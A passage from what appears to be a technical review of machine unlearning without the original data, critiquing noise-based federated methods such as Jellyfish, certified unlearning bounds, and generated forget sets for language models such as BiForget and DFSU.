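Jellyfish is in a worse position, because its unlearning stage has no loss on retained data. With no pressure to forget, its solution is the original model. Adding pressure moves it away from that model, but no setting is guaranteed to lead to the retrained one. Zhao and colleagues tested no noise-based methods, but they found that pure gradient ascent, which also lacks a loss on retained data, produced models far from retrained ones. Jellyfish's drift loss should prevent the worst of this, but it keeps the weights near the original model rather than the retrained one.

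### Jellyfish's divergence figures

Wang and colleagues do report two distances from the retrained model. One is the L2 distance, on which noise did slightly worse than real photographs. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

It is zero when the distributions match and largest when they do not overlap. The maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ with natural logarithms.

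For removing one CIFAR-10 class, the divergence was 0.606 with either noise or real photographs. By this measure noise did as well as real data, but both results are at 87 per cent of the maximum and very far from retraining. The maximum is $\ln 2$ if the logarithms are natural, which they almost certainly are, because the version of Jellyfish without the gradient mask and the version without the hard loss both scored 0.69315, which is $\ln 2$ to five decimal places.

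However, the figures can't be ordinary averages over test images. With ten classes, an average divergence of 0.606 would require an average L2 distance of at least 0.55 between the probabilities, but the reported distance is 0.128. The nine versions in the ablation study also have only three distinct divergence values among them, although their L2 distances range from 0.106 to 0.944.

One calculation does reproduce all three values to five decimals. It compares two lists of eleven numbers, treating each distinct number as a separate outcome. If the lists have no number in common, the divergence is 0.69315. If they share one number, it is 0.63013, and if that number appears once in one list and twice in the other, it is 0.60635. The lists might hold the accuracy on each of the ten classes plus the overall accuracy. The shared number would then be the zero for the forgotten class, which would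 explain why only the two versions that still recognised the class reached the maximum.

That is a reconstruction, and Wang and colleagues don't explain their computation clearly enough to confirm it or rule it out. If it is right, the divergence mostly repeats the information in forget accuracy. Either way, the matching values of 0.606 are poor evidence that noise and photographs erase the class equally well.

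Their third comparison, a t-test, is no clearer. They introduce it as a measure of similarity to the retrained model, so a small p-value would be a bad sign. They then present small p-values as a success because these show a difference from the original model, but a ruined model would also differ from the original.

### Reconstructing the class from the weights

Chundawat and colleagues also tested AllCNN with model inversion, which searches for an input that the model assigns to a chosen class. The class to be forgotten was the digit 0 in MNIST. Twelve attacks on the original model produced vaguely circular patterns, while attacks on the retrained model and the gated knowledge transfer student produced only random patterns. The researchers didn't test Min-Max this way.

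A failed attack is weak evidence of erasure. The attack uses the score for the forgotten class to guide its search, so it can fail because that score has become useless, even if the features are intact. For Jellyfish, the test would also be partly circular, since the update trains the model to reject the results of this kind of search.

The threat model is also too weak for federated learning because it assumes that the attacker has never had an earlier version of the model. In Jellyfish, the server sends the global model to every client, so any client that kept an old copy can run the attack on that copy.

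### Testing the features themselves

A more direct test is to replace the last layer, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did for unlearnable examples. A researcher would freeze the features of the original, unlearned and retrained models and fit a new ten-class layer to each, using real photographs that include cats. If the unlearned model then recognised new cats about as accurately as the original, its cat features would have survived. Accuracy close to the retrained model's would mean they were gone, at least in a form that a single layer can use.

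Many would probably remain after Jellyfish, which is designed to keep most weights close to their old values. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Chundawat and colleagues ran this kind of probe.

The *Jellyfish* paper has no relearning or inversion test either. Its appendix only repeats the accuracy and distance measurements on the training images, where forget accuracy was zero in five of the six settings and 0.62 per cent in the other. The relearning results for Min-Max can't substitute for such a test, because Min-Max used error-minimising noise in place of the classes to keep. The omission is serious, because relearning or adversarial testing reversed apparent forgetting in several studies that Zhao and colleagues cite. A relearning test would also have taken little extra work, since Wang and colleagues already had the retrained models and real photographs it requires.

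## Can noise stand in for single records, and can the result be guaranteed?

Many deletion requests cover only some of the records in a class. Error-minimising noise doesn't work for these requests because it depends on the class label, not the records.

Suppose two clients each want to remove one picture labelled "cat" from the same model. Anna's picture shows an ordinary black cat, and Ben's shows a mislabelled chair. Both clients make their noise by minimising the same loss, $-\log p_{\text{cat}}$, which doesn't depend on either picture. Their noise therefore differs only by chance, and the server makes essentially the same update for both. Retraining without Anna's picture would change almost nothing, while retraining without Ben's would probably stop the model from calling his chair a cat. If the two retrained models are a distance $\Delta$ apart, any single model is at least $\Delta/2$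 away from one of them. The update therefore can't match both retrained models, however well the clients optimise their noise.

### One client out of ten

Suppose ten clients each hold 500 of the 5,000 cat pictures in CIFAR-10's training set, and one asks the server to remove its 500. Wang and colleagues aim for a model close to one retrained on the retain set, which here includes the other nine clients' 4,500 cat pictures.

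| Clients asking to remove their cats | Cats left in the retain set | Retrained model | Successful update on noise for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,500 | Still recognises cats | Stops recognising cats |
| Nine | 500 | Probably recognises cats less well | Stops recognising cats |
| Ten | 0 | Never answers "cat" | Stops recognising cats |

The noise targets what should be forgotten only in the last row. In the first row, it removes what the model learned about cats from all ten clients.

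Retraining changes little in a case like the first row, even in an experiment without clients. In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) retrained a linear classifier without a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures, taken from all the classes. The retrained classifier correctly classified 72 per cent of the removed pictures, the same as for test pictures.

Jellyfish's repair stage makes the conflict worse. The other nine clients still have cat data, so they would notice the fall in accuracy and could ask for a repair. They would then make noise for "cat" as a retained class, using the same loss as the client that wanted its cat data removed. The server would be training the model to accept the same kind of input that it had just trained the model to reject.

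### When one person is one class

When each person is a class, as in face recognition, noise for a person's label targets the right class if that person asks to be forgotten entirely. It fails if the person wants only one photograph removed, or if the model's labels cover groups of people, such as age groups.

Forgetting a group within a broader label should change the model's predictions only partly, and methods can easily change them too much. In *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, Dine and Furon (2026) trained a classifier to separate vehicles from animals and then removed the aeroplanes. The retrained model still classified 59.1 per cent of aeroplanes as vehicles, because it had learned about vehicles from cars, ships and trucks. Gradient ascent on the real aeroplane pictures reduced this to zero, and SalUn reduced it to 0.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on the retained pictures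 left it at 95.7 per cent. The best of Dine and Furon's own methods reached 61.9 per cent.

All these methods had access to the real pictures. Noise optimised for "vehicle" could represent trucks as easily as aeroplanes, so it would not be aimed at the group to be forgotten.

### What the model has to remember

Having the real records is not always enough either. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies an unlearning method that receives the trained model and the forget set, but no information about the retained data beyond what the model stores.

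One example uses the median, the middle value of a sorted list, as the "model". The lists (−10, −10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 10, 10) both have median 0. If two zeros are deleted from each, the medians become −10 and 10. The unlearning method gets the same input in both cases, a model of 0 and a request to remove two zeros, and that input is not enough to determine which answer is right.

To turn this into a general bound, Radić and colleagues require

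$$d_\alpha\big(\bar{A}(M, U),\, \bar{A}(W, \emptyset)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is the trained model, $U$ the forget set, $W$ the retrained model and $\bar{A}$ the unlearning method. The Rényi divergence $d_\alpha$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match. The retrained model also goes through the unlearning method, with an empty request $\emptyset$, because many methods add random noise to the weights. A second condition requires an empty request to leave the model almost unchanged. Without it, a method that always returned the same useless model would pass.

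Now suppose $N$ datasets all produce the same trained model, but removing the same records from each leads to retrained models at least $\Delta$ apart. Let $u$ be the probability that an empty request moves a model by more than some distance smaller than $\Delta/2$. For a training procedure with no randomness, and with $\gamma = (\alpha-1)/\alpha$, the bound is

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\Big\{\log N + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u),\;\; \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\log\tfrac{N-1}{N} - \log u\Big\}$$

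The method's single output distribution for all $N$ cases has to resemble $N$ others that barely overlap. As a result, the more reliably a method leaves a model alone when there is nothing to forget, the weaker its guarantee has to be. With $\alpha = 2$ and two datasets, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 3.2 when $u = 0.01$ and at least 7.8 when $u = 0.0001$.

For a hard-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that puts the widest possible gap between two classes, deleting one record can move the retrained weights by any distance, so no finite $\varepsilon$ covers every dataset. This is partly because the weight vector can be arbitrarily long. If the classifier keeps only the vector's direction, the same construction gives a distance of $\sqrt{2}$.

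The paper's second result says how much a model must store to avoid such collisions. Take a classifier that labels every number above some threshold as positive, and stores only the smallest positive example. If that example is deleted, the classifier needs the next one, and if fifty are deleted it needs the fifty-first. For a dataset of $n$ numbers drawn from $V$ possible values, ordinary training stores $\log(V/n)$ bits of information about the data in the construction that Radić and colleagues use. Supporting deletions of up to $m$ records takes at least

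$$m\Big[\log\tfrac{V}{n} - \beta\log\big(\tfrac{V}{n}-1\big) - h(\beta)\Big]$$

bits, where $\beta$ is the allowed probability of failing to recover the retrained model and $h(\beta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If $V/n$ is 1,024, ordinary training stores 10 bits. Supporting deletions of up to 50 records takes 500 bits if the method never fails, and about 427 if it may fail a tenth of the time.

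Deleting single records can be just as hard. For ridge regression, a standard linear method, Radić and colleagues construct datasets whose fitted coefficients are always zero, so the model contains no information about which dataset produced it. Deleting single records still requires information proportional to the size of the dataset.

These are worst-case results, and they don't predict that a particular image classifier will fail. If a model stored its whole training set, an unlearning method could always recover the retained data and retrain the model on it. Large networks memorise a lot, but Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use what they memorise.

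### If the forget set is missing too

Radić and colleagues do not study this case, so what follows is an inference from their results. They count the 2022 zero-shot methods among those that update a model using the forget examples, although those methods use neither the forgotten nor the retained data.

A method that needs only the model and a class label could also run when the forget set is available, by using the label and ignoring the images. It is therefore a special case of the methods in the paper, so the lower bounds apply to it too.

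Single records are harder for the server because memorisation no longer helps. Even if the model stored every training picture, a request to "remove one of the cats" would not identify which one. If removing each of $N$ cats separately would produce $N$ clearly different models, the proof works with $N$ requests in place of $N$ datasets and gives the same bound. For ordinary cats those models would be nearly identical, so the bound would be weak, but the server could then leave the model unchanged.

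When the forget set is a whole class, the label identifies it. The bounds for the threshold and support vector examples don't directly apply here, because in those examples other records with the deleted label remain in the training set. The bounds therefore leave open whether noise can match retraining for a whole class.

### Guarantees about the weights

Certified unlearning replaces empirical tests with a mathematical guarantee. The usual form, called $(\epsilon, \delta)$, requires that for every set $T$ of possible models

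$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in T] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\text{reference} \in T] + \delta$$

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. The reference is the retrained model after an empty request. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, provide such a guarantee when the retained data is missing but a similar "surrogate" dataset is available. Their method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. To remove $m$ of $n$ records, it takes the step

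$$\hat{w} = w + \frac{m}{n-m}\,\hat{H}_r^{-1}\, g, \qquad \hat{H}_r = \frac{nH_s - mH_f}{n-m}$$

where $g$ is the average gradient of the loss on the real forget set, $H_f$ is the Hessian on that set and $H_s$ is the Hessian on the surrogate data. The step raises the loss on the forgotten records, but the inverse Hessian keeps it small in directions that would quickly hurt the retained ones.

The method then adds random Gaussian noise to the weights. This noise hides the remaining difference from retraining and is unrelated to error-minimising noise. Its standard deviation is

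$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

where $\Delta$ is now an upper limit on the distance between the weights $\hat{w}$ and the retrained weights. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ is 4.8 times $\Delta$. If the surrogate and original datasets are the same size, the limit is

$$\Delta = \Delta_0 + \|g\|\,\frac{2mnb\,\text{TV}}{(nc - mb)^2}$$

The first part, $\Delta_0$, is the error the step would have even with the real data. TV is the total variation distance between the surrogate and original distributions, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't overlap. A poorer surrogate therefore means more noise in the weights. The constants $c$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. The forget set must also be small. If $b$ is 100 times $c$, the forget set must contain less than 1 per cent of the data.

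This proof requires $c$ to be positive everywhere, so that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Ordinary deep networks don't meet that condition. Basaran and colleagues mostly use linear classifiers on top of fixed features, or a linear approximation to a network. When they used the approximation to remove one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy was 5.1 per cent on that class and 93.5 per cent on the retained training pictures, compared with 4.2 and 93.2 per cent when they used statistics from the real data.

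The certificate also assumes that the total variation distance (TV) is known. Without the original data, Basaran and colleagues estimate this distance by training a second model on the surrogate and drawing synthetic inputs from the original classifier. They acknowledge that the guarantee weakens if the estimate is too low. They also tune the loss constants for each experiment, so the reported runs have approximate certificates at best.

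Ahmed and colleagues estimate the Hessian without the surrogate. They perturb the weights of a linear classifier in many random directions, measure how the loss on the forget set changes, and fit a Hessian to those changes. This treats the forgotten records as if they were a sample of the retained ones. Their theorem bounds the size of the gradient of the loss on the retained data after the update. This gradient would be zero for a perfectly retrained linear model.

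The results depend on how much the model has to forget. With a random 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 removed, the unlearned and retrained classifiers had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point. The gap was two to four points at 10 per cent and 14 or 15 points at 15 per cent. Doubling the number of nudges from 500 to 1,000 reduced the gap at 10 per cent to at most one point.

The method suits random deletions because the forgotten pictures resemble the retained ones. It doesn't suit deleting a whole class, such as cats, because lowering the "cat" score raises the loss on cats and tends to lower it on everything else. The loss on cats is therefore a poor guide to the curvature of the retained loss. Another weakness in the theory is that the argument for substituting forgotten data needs very small steps, while the bound on the Hessian assumes random steps of a fixed, much larger size.

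*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) provides a certificate aimed at neural networks. That method relies on noisy fine-tuning on retained data, according to *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), but a zero-shot method has no retained data.

### A guarantee about average outputs

Dine and Furon set aside the weights and limit how far the model's outputs are from the ideal ones. Their "proxies" are simple statistical models of the data, such as one bell curve per class, and not synthetic pictures. One proxy, $\hat{p}$, describes all the training data, and the other, $\hat{p}_r$, describes only the retained data. The difference between their predictions corrects the original model's scores $z(x)$:

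$$z(x) + \eta\,\big[\log \hat{p}_r(\cdot \mid x) - \log \hat{p}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the proxy for all the data assigns a picture a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and the retained-data proxy assigns 0.3 and 0.7. At $\eta = 1$, the correction halves the weight on "cat" and multiplies the weight on "dog" by 1.75. After rescaling to sum to 1, an original prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.72 and 0.28.

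A search finds the largest safe value of $\eta$. Up to that value, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal predictions is no larger than it was before unlearning, provided $\hat{p}_r$ is closer to the ideal than $\hat{p}$ is. This bound alone does not guarantee that unlearning reduces the average divergence. A second bound is tighter, but it depends on how well the proxies fit and on the original model's training error.

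The owner can check the condition on held-out retained data, and the method leaves the model unchanged if the check fails. But checking the part that concerns forgotten data requires the ideal model's predictions on that data, which nobody has. Dine and Furon argue that this part usually matters little because the forget set is small. That is reasonable for an average over all inputs, but it leaves almost no guarantee about one picture among 50,000. They state that the result is not a privacy guarantee for individual examples.

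One version, DIR-2C, needs only the class counts from the retain set. For a forgotten picture, it reduces the probability of the true class in proportion to the share of that class being removed. If one of the ten clients removes its cats and the model gives one of those pictures a "cat" probability of 0.95, the new target is $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. If all ten clients remove their cats, the target is zero. Jellyfish could use the same rule to set targets for its noise. The server would then no longer erase every client's cats at one client's request, though it still couldn't single out that client's pictures.

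### What a guarantee for noise would have to measure

None of these guarantees covers error-minimising noise as it stands, because each starts from real records.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Real data it uses | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basaran and colleagues | Difference from retraining in the distribution of weights | Forget set, plus a surrogate for the rest | Bowl-shaped loss and a known distance to the surrogate |
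| Ahmed and colleagues | Gradient on the retained data | Forget set | Linear model, with forgotten data that behaves like retained data |
| Dine and Furon | Average divergence from the ideal outputs | Forget and retain sets | A retained-data proxy that fits the ideal better than the full-data proxy |

The step used by Basaran and colleagues shows what is missing. If a client replaced the real gradient $g$ with a gradient $\tilde{g}$ computed on noise, and the retained Hessian were known exactly, the resulting weights would change by at most

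$$\frac{m}{(n-m)\,c}\,\|\tilde{g} - g\|$$

$\Delta$ would have to include this extra error, and the noise in the weights would grow with it. For 500 of 50,000 records and $c = 0.1$, the extra error is about a tenth of the gap between the gradients. So a guarantee of this kind needs limits on both that gap and the error in the Hessian.

Error-minimising noise would do badly on this measure. Its loss is close to zero, so $\tilde{g}$ is too, and the gap is about as long as $g$. The certificate would be no better than if the client had sent no stand-in. A client could instead optimise its noise to match $g$, but the server may then be able to reconstruct the client's pictures from that gradient.

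The server cannot measure the gap, because the model and the label don't determine $g$. The client could, but it would have to do so before deleting the pictures and then send the server the gap's length, a single number that should reveal much less than the gradient would. Even then, the bound would hold only for a bowl-shaped loss and not for the ResNets in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

For single records, a guarantee can be arranged before training. Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that including or leaving out one record barely changes the distribution of trained models. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* protects the data before training, and the guarantee also covers everything later derived from the protected data. An update on error-minimising noise would preserve either kind of protection, since it uses only the model and a label. But an unchanged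 model would keep the same protection and still recognise cats, so the guarantee does not show that the update made the model forget a class.

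## Do stand-ins for forgotten data work for language models?

A language model can write its own stand-ins for the forgotten data. If someone asks it about Harry Potter, it produces paragraphs that an unlearning method can then train it to stop producing. Researchers therefore use generated text where the image methods use optimised noise. Nobody appears to have used error-minimising noise as a language model's forget set.

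### Why the noise doesn't carry over to text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Its loss on a text $x$ is

$$L(x; \theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. In an image classifier, the label "cat" determines what the noise should represent, but this formula has no such label. An optimiser that lowered the loss freely would end up with whatever the model finds most predictable, perhaps one phrase repeated over and over, and nothing would steer it towards Harry Potter. If some other rule kept the search on topic, the result would usually be fluent prose, because fluent text tends to have a low loss.

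Text also can't change in small steps. A pixel value can move from 120 to 121, but no word is one step along from "love". Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, adapted Huang and colleagues' protective noise to text by replacing the pixel steps with a search. Their method swaps one word per text, choosing the substitute $s$ that minimises

$$e_s^\top \nabla_{e_w} L$$

Here $e_s$ is the list of numbers that represents the word $s$ inside the network, and $e_w$ is the same for the original word. The product estimates which swap would lower the loss most. In a test on news articles in four classes, five substitute words made up at least 91 per cent of the first set of swaps within each class, and no substitute appeared in more than one class. The search had found a shortcut like the one in unlearnable images, but it needed class labels to find it.

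Developers usually fine-tune large language models on open-ended answers, which have no class labels. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that a low training loss may do these models little harm, because they already know so much from earlier training. Its method instead rewrites text so that a test model trained on it performs worse. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes a method more similar to error-minimising noise, a "security vector" that makes a model behave during fine-tuning as if it had already learned some harmful behaviour. This leaves training little to correct, and the developer switches the vector off afterwards. These methods prevent learning but don't remove anything a model already knows.

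*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) and *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) describe unlearning methods for language models that add random noise to the numbers representing the words of the forget set. The noise is not optimised, and both methods need the real text.

### From a topic's name to a forget set

The benchmark *RWKU* (2024) supplies only the target's name and the original model, and the model generates the forget set. Later methods prompt the model for more structured output. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) prompts it for facts that link the target to other things, such as Harry Potter to Hogwarts. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) prompts it for short statements about the target and its connections, and *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) extracts up to 100 names and concepts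 from its answers to probing questions. *Confess What You Know* (2026) explains that structured output is preferable because the personal facts a model has memorised are hard to isolate in free text.

A different model can also write the stand-in data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give GPT-4o-mini only the name of a domain. It divides the domain into 10 subdomains and writes 20 bullet points on each subdomain for each of four reader levels, from primary school to PhD. It then expands each of the 800 points into five textbook-style chapters, and the 20,000 longest sentences become the forget set.

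They tested two models with three unlearning methods, scoring each result by how much the model forgot and how much general ability it kept. On a multiple-choice quiz about Harry Potter, the textbook sentences scored higher than excerpts from the novels in all six combinations of model and method. With Llama 3 and a method called RMU, the excerpts reduced quiz accuracy from 75.6 to 36.8 per cent and general ability by 34 per cent. The textbook sentences reduced accuracy to 26.2 per cent, about what guessing would give, and general ability by only 2 per cent. The scores warrant some caution because, in two of the six combinations, the results table lists the same accuracies for both forget sets but different scores.

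The quiz may favour the textbook because it tests facts, which textbooks state directly, while novels are mostly narrative and dialogue. The textbook scored worse than expert-collected forget sets on hazardous knowledge in five of six settings for biosecurity and four of six for cybersecurity.

### How BiForget works

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Domains to Instances* that the model undergoing unlearning should generate its own forget set, because another model has learned different things. Their method, BiForget, has one mode for forgetting whole domains and another for forgetting specific statements.

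The domain mode works as follows:

1. The target model lists points in the domain, such as characters or concepts.
2. It answers standard prompts about each point at several levels of randomness, and BiForget keeps the answers that belong to the domain.
3. BiForget regularly measures the average distance in meaning between all the answers, and stops when that average changes by less than 0.001.
4. It then sends 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around the model's refusals. One asks the model to play a villain explaining his plans.
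5. Finally, the model writes up to 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. BiForget keeps those in which even the least likely fifth of the tokens have a fairly high probability, which suggests memorisation.

The last step is the closest to error-minimising noise because it finds inputs with a low loss, though it selects them instead of optimising them. The stopping rule in step 3 doesn't show that the answers cover all the information stored in the model, because the average distance stabilises in any large sample from the same source.

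GPT-5 wrote the prompt templates once, and the target model writes all the data. A Harry Potter dataset took about five hours to generate on one H100 graphics processor.

For specific statements, BiForget prompts the model to rephrase each one and puts both the original and the new version in the forget set. This mode can't help an owner who has lost the original statements.

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for letting the target model write the data. If $g_f$ is the average loss gradient on the real forgotten text and $g(q)$ is the average on text from a generator $q$, then

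$$\|g(q) - g_f\| \le L\, W_1(q, p_f)$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes between texts, and the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how far the generator's texts are from the forgotten ones, whose distribution is $p_f$. They assume that the target model's texts are closer than another model's would be, and conclude that the gradient on its texts is closer too. But a smaller upper bound on the gap between gradients doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

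In one simple case, the gap is as bad as for error-minimising noise. Suppose the model samples replies from its own unaltered probabilities, and the update computes the loss on those replies given the same prompts. Apart from its sign, the expected gradient is then

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This calculation is not from the paper. Unlike the gradients from error-minimising noise, those from individual replies are not small, but they cancel out on average. BiForget's gradient won't be exactly zero, because it varies the randomness, discards some replies, and uses a finite sample, which leaves a remainder. Still, text written by the model does not automatically give the right update.

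### BiForget's results

The Harry Potter test uses a model trained on the books, so it compares generated text with real training text. Each cell in the table gives the score on questions about the books, then the score on retained material. A retrained model scores 28.90 and 74.5. NPO is a more stable alternative to gradient ascent, and the KL versions add a penalty for changing the model's other outputs. OBLIVIATE comes from Xu and colleagues' own group.

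| Unlearning method | Real book | Zhu and colleagues' textbook method | BiForget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0.92 / 0.53 | 0 / 0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 10.12 / 11.98 | 15.26 / 9.23 | 14.76 / 20.71 |
| NPO | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| NPO with KL | 12.42 / 14.49 | 12.49 / 9.33 | 12.75 / 20.77 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0 / 9.05 | 0 / 5.58 | 0 / 15.58 |

Unlearning with BiForget's text damages the model less than unlearning with the book in three of the five rows, and the model forgets about as much in most of them. But every model in the table scores more than 70 per cent below the retrained model on retained material, so these results are weak evidence about whether generated text could support good unlearning. BiForget's set is also half the size of the book's, which may have meant fewer updates and therefore less damage. In the same three rows, the textbook led to lower scores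 on retained material than the real book did. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with other models and methods.

Xu and colleagues report that BiForget's text is also more "relevant" than the book, measured by how close it is in meaning to the domain's name. The model trained on the book, so this measure can't show how well a stand-in matches the training data. Text may score higher simply because it mentions Harry Potter often.

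For hazardous knowledge, Xu and colleagues compared BiForget with text collected by experts. Llama 3 originally answered 71 per cent of the biosecurity questions correctly. BiForget reduced this to between 24 and 29 per cent, compared with 28 to 32 per cent for the expert set. On cybersecurity, the expert set did better with all three methods. Llama 3 had originally answered only 47 per cent of those questions correctly, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it knew too little to write a good forget set.

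The rephrasing mode was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. TOFU's "forget quality" is a p-value from comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a higher value means the two are harder to tell apart. When removing 1 per cent of the authors, adding rephrasings raised it from 0.08 to 0.92 for OBLIVIATE, but by no more than 0.13 for the other four methods. At 10 per cent, OBLIVIATE gained only 0.01. The original text stayed in the forget set throughout, so these gains show that rephrasings are a useful addition to it but don't show that they can replace it.

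### Synthetic personal records

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of real and synthetic forget data in *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*. They trained Pythia, a family of small open models, on ordinary text mixed with 500 records containing personal details. Their method, DFSU, fills sentence templates with random details and feeds the resulting sentences to the model. A second network, trained to reconstruct text from the model's output probabilities, then generates the synthetic records.

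Another language model marks the private tokens in these records. The update then raises the loss on those tokens and lowers it on the rest of the sentence. Zhou and colleagues ran the same update on the real records for comparison. Each cell gives the percentage of private details the model reveals, followed by its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Model | Before unlearning | After, with real records | After, with synthetic records |
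|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 4.64 / 13.71 | 0.69 / 14.11 | 0.75 / 14.09 |
| Pythia-410M | 28.78 / 8.39 | 0.06 / 8.69 | 0.13 / 8.83 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24.76 / 7.02 | 0.63 / 7.13 | 1.00 / 7.23 |

The synthetic records work almost as well as the real ones. However, the method is not entirely "data-free", because the templates come from the real records and the second network learns from a training corpus. About 100 synthetic records were enough for nearly the full effect on all 500 real ones, which suggests that the update suppresses a kind of detail, such as network addresses, rather than particular records. Error-minimising noise has the same limitation, since noise made for the class "cat" represents the whole class rather than particular images.

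### The original text is not always a better forget set

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) search for instructions that make Llama 3 produce varied examples of what it should forget. The search adjusts lists of numbers that act as prompts, which is the closest these methods come to adjusting pixels. For toxic language, the best instruction it found simply asked for a toxic and insulting response.

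When the updates were adjusted to remove about the same amount of toxicity, perplexity rose from 7.21 to 7.81 with the model's own text and to 10.40 with text from existing datasets. The method still takes its opening prompts from existing datasets, and the dataset text used for comparison may not have been part of Llama's training data.

For songs and books, the original text is hard to identify. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus, and such lyrics turn up even in computer code and a restaurant review. When they made six models unlearn 50 works using the exact passages from the test, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by 99.4 per cent on average for those works, but also by 86.3 per cent for works that nobody had asked to remove. A stand-in that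 matched the original text perfectly would have the same side effects.

### Does the knowledge come back?

Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered paraphrased questions after unlearning on TOFU's fixed question templates, so BiForget adds rephrasings. They also attacked models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, using prompts optimised by a search to recover that knowledge. Under attack, models that had unlearned with BiForget's text gave fewer correct answers than models that had unlearned with the other forget sets.

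Membership inference gave a less favourable result. On the Harry Potter task, all 15 combinations of method and forget set scored outside the target range of −5 to 5 per cent, where zero means that the attack does as well on the unlearned model as on a retrained one. The closest score, −5.77 per cent, came from using the real book as the forget set.

The main experiments on BiForget, DFSU and the textbook sets don't include a relearning test, so it is unknown whether a little further training would bring the forgotten knowledge back.

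### What the search can miss

Generated text and error-minimising noise both use the model's own responses to locate what it has learned, so both can miss knowledge that those responses don't reveal. A language model may refuse to answer, or leave out something it would include if the question were more specific. It may also generate a false fact, and unlearning that fact doesn't remove the true one.

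BiForget's extra probes give some evidence of such gaps. Under gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the membership inference score was −15.08 with both probes and −24.46 without them, about the same as for the real book. The probes seem to have turned up material that ordinary prompts missed, but the evidence is weak because gradient ascent had destroyed the model's performance on everything else.

Stand-ins for text can overlap more with the original data than stand-ins for images. A generated paragraph about Hogwarts uses many of the same words as the original, so the two should activate similar features from the first layer onwards, whereas optimised images do so only in the late layers. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* that unlearning still works on incomplete or rewritten text if the core meaning survives, so a stand-in doesn't need the original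 wording.

A forget set about a real person is a readable record of what the model has learned about them, so the model's owner has to protect it during unlearning and delete it afterwards. Noise mostly avoids this privacy problem.
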